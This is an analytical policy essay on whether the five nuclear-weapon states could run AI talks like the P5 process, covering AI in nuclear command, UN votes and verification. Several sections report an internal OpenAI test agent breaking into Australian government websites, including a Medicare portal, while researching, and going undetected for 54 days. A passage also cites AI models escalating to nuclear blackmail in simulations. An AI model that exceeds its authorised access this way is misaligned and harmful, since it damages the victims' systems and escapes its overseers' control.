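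China was angry with the United States on both occasions in 2024, and it seems to have chosen which talks to leave. Leaving the bilateral talks hurt only the United States, whereas leaving the P5 would also have offended non-nuclear-weapon states, many of them developing countries whose support China wants, and China would have lost the chair. The 1992 talks were not based on a treaty, and leaving them did not risk offending a similar group of states.

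### What would happen to AI talks

A five-power AI channel would be more like the arms sales talks, because it would have no treaty and governments could leave with few consequences. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are also already a dispute about AI, and new limits could give Beijing a reason to walk out, as the F-16 sale did in 1992. If the channel reported to other states, for example through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, a government that left might have to explain its decision to them.

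Five-power talks on AI would face the same disputes over dates, venues and rank, because the five would again decide by consensus. Governments would also be reluctant to disclose how capable their models were, or how easily someone could steal them. Once the United States and China had a working channel of their own, they might lose interest in the larger one, as seems to be happening with nuclear weapons.

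Talks on AI would have one advantage over the nuclear talks, where the five states ran out of things to do in 2015 after finishing the projects they could all accept. AI incidents keep happening, and each raises practical questions about what went wrong and who should have warned whom. Officials would therefore have new cases to discuss at every meeting, even if they never agreed on a joint text.

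The expert meetings since 2022 suggest that low-level AI talks could survive a war. Such talks would be of limited help in an emergency, though, because the nuclear experts have met only a few times a year, and in some years it took weeks to arrange a date. A warning about an escaped AI agent would have to go through an office staffed at all hours.

In 2012, P5 delegations toured the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which exchanges notices about missiles and military activities with other governments. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would still warn of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement with the United States. Those warnings need no agenda, host or joint statement, and neither government wanted the other to mistake a test launch for an attack.

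## Can the five agree on AI in nuclear command?

AI in nuclear command and control should be the easiest AI subject for the five to agree on. The officials who attend P5 meetings already work on nuclear doctrine, and governments run these systems, so no company would have to consent. All five have also promised, in some form, to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. But they have never made that promise together, and in November 2026 three of them left it out of a joint declaration after discussing it for weeks.

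### Where AI can enter

An order to launch comes near the end of a long process. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions in the American system: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces afterwards. Shanahan is a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. AI could enter at several points:

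- In early warning, a model could search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. It might notice a real one sooner than an operator would, or mistake something harmless for an attack.
- In data fusion, software combines reports from many sensors and intelligence sources into a single picture. An error in one source can then distort the whole picture.
- In planning, a program could suggest targets or give a leader a ranked list of responses.
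- With launch authority, software could give the order itself or carry it out without waiting for a person.

A promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only launch authority. Suppose a satellite detects flashes over a rival's missile fields. A model compares the flashes with radio traffic and troop movements and estimates a 95% chance that an attack has begun. Another program ranks three responses, and the president, with six minutes to decide, picks the top one. The government has kept its promise, even though nearly everything the president knew came from software.

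People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Shanahan also worries that leaders may not realise AI has shaped what they are reading. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. An intelligence analyst with no nuclear duties could use a chatbot to summarise reports, and the summary could end up in a briefing on whether to launch.

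A different risk is that planning tools might favor escalation. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru cites research from King's College London in which AI models turned to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. A tool designed for military planners might behave differently, but a leader with only a few minutes to decide would not have time to check.

Governments still have good reasons to want AI in these systems. Better early warning could expose a false alarm, and Shanahan expects AI to be useful for warhead safety and for monitoring arms control agreements. But he thinks the dangers probably outweigh the benefits where AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

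In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. The testimony, quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), was about interpreting large amounts of data. No government has promised to keep AI out of that work.

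### What each government has promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most detailed commitment, in a joint working paper in 2022. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that they did not mention AI. But "informing" a decision could include early warning and data fusion, so the three governments promised more than a human decision to launch. They also kept wide discretion, because each can decide which actions are critical, and "involvement" might mean only that an officer watches a screen.

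The American commitment has survived a change of president. In 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions. The United States has been less willing to put this in texts meant for other countries. In 2023, the State Department included the three-power wording in its draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

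China made its clearest commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the readouts quoted by Kimball. Their statement is narrower than the three-power text because it does not cover the information behind the decision. It is not binding, and Trump and Xi have not publicly repeated it.

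In its May 2026 national report, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that new technology would not change this. The wording is broad enough to cover early warning, but it leaves room for software to play a role too, and the passage Kimball quotes does not specify what Russian software is allowed to do.

### The votes on resolution 80/23

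Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. No other nuclear-armed state supported it.

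The Assembly demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems would never initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The table compares this with the two earlier commitments.

| Use of AI | Biden and Xi, 2024 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
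|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and data fusion | Not covered | Covered if "critical" to informing a decision | Covered within nuclear command systems |
| Planning and choice of targets | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered within nuclear command systems |
| Order to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary intelligence tools whose results reach leaders | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Probably not covered |

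The reasons for the votes are less clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American warning about "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, but the US delegation was explaining its vote on another resolution, about military AI in general. Pravda.Ru reports that the nuclear-armed states complained of vague language that could restrict military development, but it does not quote any of them.

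When the Assembly's First Committee approved both resolutions on 6 November, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the general one. France and the United Kingdom therefore seem to have objected to something specific in the nuclear one, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). They may have found it too broad, since human control over communications systems could, read literally, apply to equipment that relays messages automatically. They may also have disliked its opening, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Both governments rely on nuclear deterrence and tend to resist texts that question it.

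These votes are poor evidence that any of the five wants to automate a launch. The four that voted against were refusing to let the Assembly write the rule. Three of them had promised human control in writing three years earlier, and Russia, the fourth, made a similar statement five months after the vote.

### Russia's objection at the Review Conference

Non-nuclear-weapon states tried again at the 2026 Review Conference. A draft of the final document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for action on the risks from AI. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) says that some version of this had unusually broad support, including from Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia called the reference unnecessary.

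On 21 May the conference president replaced the passage with a general mention of discussing "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). He was also cutting the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and had good reason to remove a sentence that one state might use to block consensus.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. This may be true of Russia, but it is doubtful of the others. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and the United States promised human control in its national report to the same conference.

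Russia's stated reason was consistent with its own report, which said that people already had the decisive role. But a government loses little by repeating its existing policy, so Russia probably had other concerns. Fakti.bg, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives a more practical one, that formal limits on nuclear command could reduce Russia's military freedom of action. This is a journalist's account, not an official statement, but it is plausible because other governments could use an agreed text to question Russia about its systems, whereas Russia can reword its own report whenever it likes. French and British diplomats had a similar mix of objections to the sentence on nuclear war in 2021.

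### Has the P5 process discussed AI?

The Japan Times (2022) reported Fu Cong's proposal to add AI to the P5 agenda, but there is no public sign that the other four took it up. Short accounts by the Chinese, Russian and British governments of the meetings they chaired in 2024 and 2025 do not mention AI.

Unofficial experts were ahead of the officials on AI. On 4 December 2024, while government experts met in Dubai to discuss doctrine, specialists from the same five countries began a three-day meeting in Geneva on principles for AI in nuclear weapons, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*. The Geneva meeting was part of the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks on nuclear risks.

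In November 2026 Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reported that the five were holding closed consultations on reducing AI risks as part of the NPT review process. The Association's own writing does not support this. Kimball, its executive director, said in July that the major nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), an August newsletter, he was still asking supporters to help press for such talks. The Association's November article on the latest P5 meeting in New York lists doctrines and postures as the subjects. Pravda.Ru may have combined news of a closed meeting with the Association's appeals for talks on AI.

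AI could still have come up in passing, since a French, British or American official explaining nuclear doctrine might well mention the 2022 commitment. Before the 2026 Review Conference, a British contributor to a European Leadership Network series wrote that Russia and, to a lesser extent, China had recently been willing to discuss specific risk-reduction tools but resisted agreeing to new measures. The contributor also described the doctrine exchanges as formal presentations that do little to test how the others interpret them. A sentence about AI in such a presentation would fall far short of the discussion Kimball wants.

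In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said all five powers had contributed money, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). Geiss said it was difficult to tell at what point people lose control as AI spreads through early warning and intelligence. The institute could study that question for the five without first asking any of them to accept a rule.

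### The pledge missing from the Shenzhen declaration

The three-way talks before the Shenzhen summit came closer to an agreement than anything in the P5 process. For weeks, Chinese, Russian and American working groups discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, a source told the South China Morning Post that the groups were concentrating on areas where consensus was possible. The source also said that China saw progress on nuclear matters as a way to stabilise its relations with the United States. According to Fakti.bg, the negotiators had largely dropped from the talks Ukraine, which China wanted Moscow and Washington to discuss directly, and the Korean Peninsula, which China saw as a matter for North Korea and the United States.

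Only the statement against nuclear war made it into the final text. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points and does not mention AI. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that it was good to have AI guardrails, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

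None of the three governments has explained the omission. Russia is the most likely to have resisted, given its objection in May, but the Americans may also have had doubts, or the negotiators may have run out of time. The sentence on nuclear war was easier to include because all three countries had endorsed it before. For AI, they had only the wording that Biden and Xi had used, which Russia had no part in.

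The declaration would not have bound anyone, and Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. So if Russia did block the pledge, it may have worried that a loose political promise would become the starting point for stricter rules. The new dialogue on nuclear risks gives the United States, Russia and China another chance to discuss AI. France and the United Kingdom are not part of it, but they would probably find a pledge on launch decisions easy to join because they promised more in 2022.

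### Checking a promise about software

Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show what software a command centre is running. Inspectors on the ground would not learn much more, because a government could show them one version of a program and install another the next day. Governments are also unlikely to let foreign experts trace how their launch orders travel, since those experts would learn where to attack the system.

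Some proposals therefore concentrate on equipment. Kimball wants governments to keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Pravda.Ru describes doing this with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and human operators who would have to handle whatever came through. An inspector could examine a diode without reading secret software, but would also have to make sure that no other cable bypassed it. Britain's 2008 proposal for a conference of weapons laboratories concerned a similar problem. Even a perfect diode would not stop a false warning from reaching the president, because it does not filter out bad information.

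Other proposals do without foreign inspectors. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states regularly report how they use AI in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds independent audits. If each government chose its own auditors, the auditors might find faults that its officials had missed, but rival governments would have little reason to believe a clean result.

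An article on the website of CNDP India, a disarmament coalition, proposes a more modest exchange between the United States and China. One government would tell the other which of the other's AI systems looked dangerous and why, and the other could comment or correct mistakes. Neither would have to volunteer a description of its own systems, although a reply or a refusal to reply could still reveal something. This would suit the P5 doctrine sessions better than an inspection scheme, and would make them less like a series of speeches.

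Verification matters least for the launch decision. Leaders rarely want to give up control of their most powerful weapons, so most governments would keep a promise to leave that decision to humans even if nobody could check it. A state that fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders might be more tempted to automate its response. Agreement on early warning is harder, because governments have strong reasons to use AI there and rivals cannot see how much they rely on it. Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival has reduced human control could be destabilising. Officials could ease some of that fear by explaining their procedures, even if other governments could not confirm every detail.

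### What this means for other AI subjects

If the five cannot agree on a sentence about human control of nuclear launches, they are unlikely to agree on rules for frontier AI. They all claim to follow nearly the same policy on launches, but they openly disagree on whether there should be international rules for AI at all. Adding governments may also make agreement harder. Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence in 2024, but the three-way talks with Russia did not produce one. This is only one comparison, and the United States changed presidents between the two.

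Failure to agree on nuclear command would be weaker evidence that the five can't cooperate on practical matters, such as warning each other of AI incidents. Nuclear command is among the most secret things a government does, but a government can warn others that a company's AI agent has escaped without revealing anything about it. In the autumn when the nuclear pledge fell through, American and Chinese officials were working on a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

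A joint promise that people will make every launch decision would be welcome, but like the January 2022 statement, it would mostly repeat what the five already say. Each delegation would do more by coming to a doctrine session prepared to describe one use of AI in its early warning and what its officers do when they doubt the result. The others would have to judge an account of software they could not inspect, as they would in talks on frontier AI whenever a government described how one of its companies had tested a new model.

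## Can five governments speak for frontier AI?

When the five governments discuss nuclear doctrine, each delegation speaks for a government that owns its weapons and decides when to use them. Companies build many of the missiles and submarines, but they do so to government order. With frontier AI, companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and officials may first hear of a new model when everyone else does. A delegation to five-power AI talks would have to make promises about work that its government does not control.

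### What each government could promise

American companies build many of the most capable models, so the American delegation's promises would matter most. On 29 September 2026, six days after Anthony Albanese announced the breach of an Australian government website, Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text has four layers:

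- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and for break-ins that nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits after quite different tests. All reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires telling a government, American or foreign, that a model has broken into something.

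The White House does have some influence over the signatories. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), such commitments could gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That may help someone who sues a company, but it would give an American diplomat little to offer at a meeting next spring.

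An American delegation could therefore make commitments about how its own agencies and armed forces would use AI, and promise to pass on whatever the government learned about accidents. To promise that companies would report accidents to the government, it would need an act of Congress, or at least a firmer agreement with the companies.

China's government, by contrast, already has binding rules that cover algorithms and training data and require companies to label AI-generated content, as The Indian Express reported. A Chinese delegation could therefore more credibly say that its companies would follow an order. But Beijing would not learn from a labeling rule that an agent had escaped from a test, and the rules give China no obligations to other states. Beijing also loses control of a model once its developer has published the weights. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself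 in July, and no Chinese official had to approve that or know about it.

The other three governments could promise less, because fewer leading developers answer to them. France shares its powers with the European Union, whose Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but the best-known laboratory in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Russia could give orders to state-controlled Sberbank, but the bank's models are well behind the American and Chinese ones. Each of the five can at least speak for its own arsenal in the nuclear talks, but most of the leading AI developers answer to just two of them, and one of those two has no binding rules.

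### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors start with the material, because nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that chips are in one way easier to control. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Training a frontier model also takes a very large data centre, so Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

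Under his scheme, a developer would have to notify its government before using more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The usual threshold when he wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Auditors would look for hidden training runs. In one proposed method he describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This would not expose any secrets, because the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

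| What to check | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | Uranium and plutonium, which are radioactive | Advanced chips, which give off nothing distinctive |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 for each controlled item | 1 to 3 at many steps |
| Large sites | Reactors, enrichment plants, missile silos | Data centres with a very high demand for power |
| Finished product | Warheads, each of which takes new material | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy |
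| Behaviour | A stored warhead does nothing by itself | An agent may do something unexpected during a test |

The first three rows are fairly encouraging for inspectors, but the last two are not. Belfield acknowledged that his scheme would be less useful if developers learned to train strong models with less computing, or to spread the work over many small sites. Even if neither happens, counting chips only helps verify promises about training. It would not have revealed the Australian breach, which happened when OpenAI was testing a model it already had. A foreign inspector would have had almost no chance of finding the breach, since OpenAI itself found it only after going through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

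### What scholars conclude from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI policy can learn from nuclear weapons, found by searching academic databases and the web. Some cover the years just after the discovery of fission, while others cover deterrence, international agreements or the safety of nuclear power. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology recur throughout these works: AI is software, private companies dominate it, it develops unusually fast, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

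Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because few of these authors want to copy a nuclear institution. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures, and point to bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. Her conclusion is reasonable, but her selection of works favors it. She left out works that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or did not make recommendations for AI, and people who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to write a detailed nuclear case study for AI.

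In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. In five-power talks, China could easily object on the same grounds to a rule that American companies already met. The study attributes the NPT's success to timing, since the superpowers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb once the two were vulnerable to each other. It finds no comparable shared interest in AI yet.

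The precedents that Hatz discusses are mostly treaties or formal bodies like the IAEA, and they do not include the P5 process. But a few authors recommend milder measures where verification is too hard, such as more openness and regular contact between experts. This is close to what the P5 states do now.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reflects poorly on informal arrangements. It compares five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It examines the purpose, powers and governance of each, and what happened when a state seemed to break the rules. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification.

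Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. Other governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, can send a team at 12 hours' notice, and the state concerned has no right to refuse.

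The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest parallel to the P5 process, because it is voluntary, works by consensus and has no way to expel a member. Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's export control lists, and other states have had to impose new controls on their own. A five-power AI channel that kept a shared list of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem, since the list would need frequent updates and any member could block one.

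Verification was not enough to save the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The United States left in 2018 even though IAEA inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Five cases are also too few to show that inspections make agreements work, and governments may accept inspectors mainly when they already intend to comply. The five and Germany negotiated the Iran deal, which shows that the five can agree on detailed inspections of another country's programme. They have never agreed to such inspections of their own weapons, and AI inspections would mostly take place in the United States and China.

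### What officials could disclose

Governments can share simple facts much more easily than complicated safeguards, and they will not tell each other how their best models work or how a thief might steal them. One of the studies Hatz reviews, on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, found that sharing complex technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

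In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute this partly to concern about companies' proprietary information, but they also quote the American ambassador's objection that a violator could still hide work at undeclared sites. Critics of AI inspections could likewise argue that inspections would expose honest companies' proprietary information and still miss work that dishonest companies hid.

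An incident notice reveals less to competitors. In its email to the Australian agency, OpenAI said that a model had used a public interface to run commands on the server. The model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records. These details helped the agency close the security gap but would not help a competitor build a better model.

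The victim may want secrecy. Information Age reports that on 18 September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI, which had already disclosed six other incidents overseas, would make the Medicare case public before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. His reason was good, because a public account of an unrepaired weakness invites other attackers. A channel that shared such notices with all five governments would create the same problem, since some of them spy on Australia.

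### The Australian breach, day by day

The agent was part of an internal OpenAI test and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026).

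The table follows the documents that the Australian government released in November 2026, in Canberra time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in their daily check | 84 |
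| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the national signals agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese's announcement in New York reaches Australia | 97 |

Albanese and most news reports count 84 days from the breach to the email, using the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email. Using the same country's dates for both gives 83 days.

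The delay had several causes. For the first 54 days nobody knew about the breach. Australia's own systems had failed to detect it, and Albanese wanted to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI then took another 29 days to send its email, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived.

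On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support laws making such reports mandatory.

### Would regular meetings have helped?

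If the five had had an AI channel in 2026, and its experts had met on the same dates as the nuclear experts did in 2024, they would have met on 23 July, when OpenAI did not know about the Australian breach, and next on 10 October, more than two weeks after Albanese had made it public. No meeting would have fallen in the weeks when a warning would have been useful.

A meeting in that period might not have helped either. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, does not establish whether Altman knew about it then. Diplomats would be less likely than a chief executive to know what a company's security team had found.

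The July meeting could have helped indirectly. The attack on Hugging Face had just taken place, and another delegation could have asked whether OpenAI's agents had got into anything else. That was the right question, because OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review prompted by the attack. But OpenAI was already asking it on its own.

By October the experts could have used the case to compare their procedures, which would have been worthwhile but would not have protected Medicare. They could have asked why the email went to a public inbox and whether the US government now expected companies to report such breaches.

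### Would a warning line have helped?

A standing line would connect offices staffed at all hours, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, which handles notices of missile launches. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 24 hours of finding a breach, and the US government had been required to tell Australia within the next 24, the Australian government would have heard by 14 August, 27 days before the email. The warning would also have gone to people expecting such messages. The Australian agency already had a security centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

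The first message would have been incomplete, because OpenAI might have known only that an agent had probably entered the portal. Some early warnings would also turn out to be wrong. A false warning would hardly have mattered in this case, since taking a statistics website offline for a few days does little harm. It would matter more for a hospital or a power grid, where switching off a system could be worse than leaving it on.

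The line would have done nothing about the first 54 days. It would also have depended on a reporting duty that American companies do not have under the accord.

Officials might not have used the line if it were reserved for serious incidents, as the one now being set up between Washington and Beijing is meant to be. The Australian agency rated the breach as "low" in impact, which was correct given the damage. The case became important because an AI system had got around restrictions on its own and nobody had noticed for weeks. A five-power line would therefore also need to cover any case in which an AI agent enters a foreign government's systems without permission, regardless of the damage. That would produce more warnings, most of them about minor events.

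### Reaching a victim outside the five

Washington would probably have warned a close ally like Australia, even if that ally had no office connected to the line. But an agent could just as easily have broken into a ministry in Iran, where the United States has no embassy and the government would not believe American officials who called the break-in an accident.

One practical argument for including five governments rather than two is that they could get warnings to more countries. Most countries are on reasonable terms with at least one of the five, so China or Russia could pass an American warning to Tehran, and Britain or France could pass a Chinese one to a government that distrusts Beijing. But an intermediary given the full warning would learn about the weakness before the victim could repair it. The intermediary should therefore get only the name of the affected ministry and a number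 to call, and the technical details should go directly to the victim.

Nuclear diplomacy has a precedent for this outside the P5 process. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed on a convention that obliges a state to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, if a nuclear accident may send radioactive material across their borders. A country can receive a warning even if it has no nuclear reactors or weapons. An AI version could use a UN office as the relay, if governments trusted it with the details.

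Countries can also deal directly with the companies. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require any company doing business in the country to report a breach to a named office within a fixed time. OpenAI wants Australian customers and has said it would accept such a duty. Under such a law, a report would have reached Canberra faster than one passed through Washington. Smaller countries have less influence over AI companies, and an Australian law would help little if the agent came from a Chinese or Russian company with no business there. A line between the five powers would be most useful in those cases.

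### Three years for a glossary

The five took nearly three years to turn a work plan into their first nuclear glossary. AI models change a great deal in that time. METR, an American organisation that tests them, measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for an 80% success rate.

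Over three years, doubling every 196 days would make the tasks nearly 50 times longer, doubling every four months 512 times longer, and doubling every 89 days about 5,000 times longer. On the middle estimate, if models can do an hour's work when the experts start on their glossary, they could do about three months of full-time work by the time the experts publish it.

These numbers are rough. The tests are mostly software tasks, and a model's score is the length of task it completes only half the time. A correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether the trend is continuing, so a three-year projection is largely guesswork.

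Some agreed terms would stay useful even if AI advances fast. "Operator", "incident" and "affected state" could mean much the same in three years as they do now. A threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations goes out of date quickly, and Belfield expected governments to keep raising it. If the five tried to define which models are dangerous, they would always be behind. They could take longer to agree on who has to warn whom, because that does not depend on what the latest model can do.

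The best defence of slow talks is that they prepare officials for an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case for the United States and China in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. In the Australian case, most of what was missing could have been settled in advance: the right office to contact, a deadline, and a rule about which breaches to report. Officials who meet only three or four times a year could agree on all of that in a year or two, even if they never agreed on what makes a model dangerous.

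An AI group could begin with a list of duty officers instead of a glossary, and test the list every few months with an unannounced message. Any government whose office failed to answer would find out within a day and could fix the problem before a real incident.
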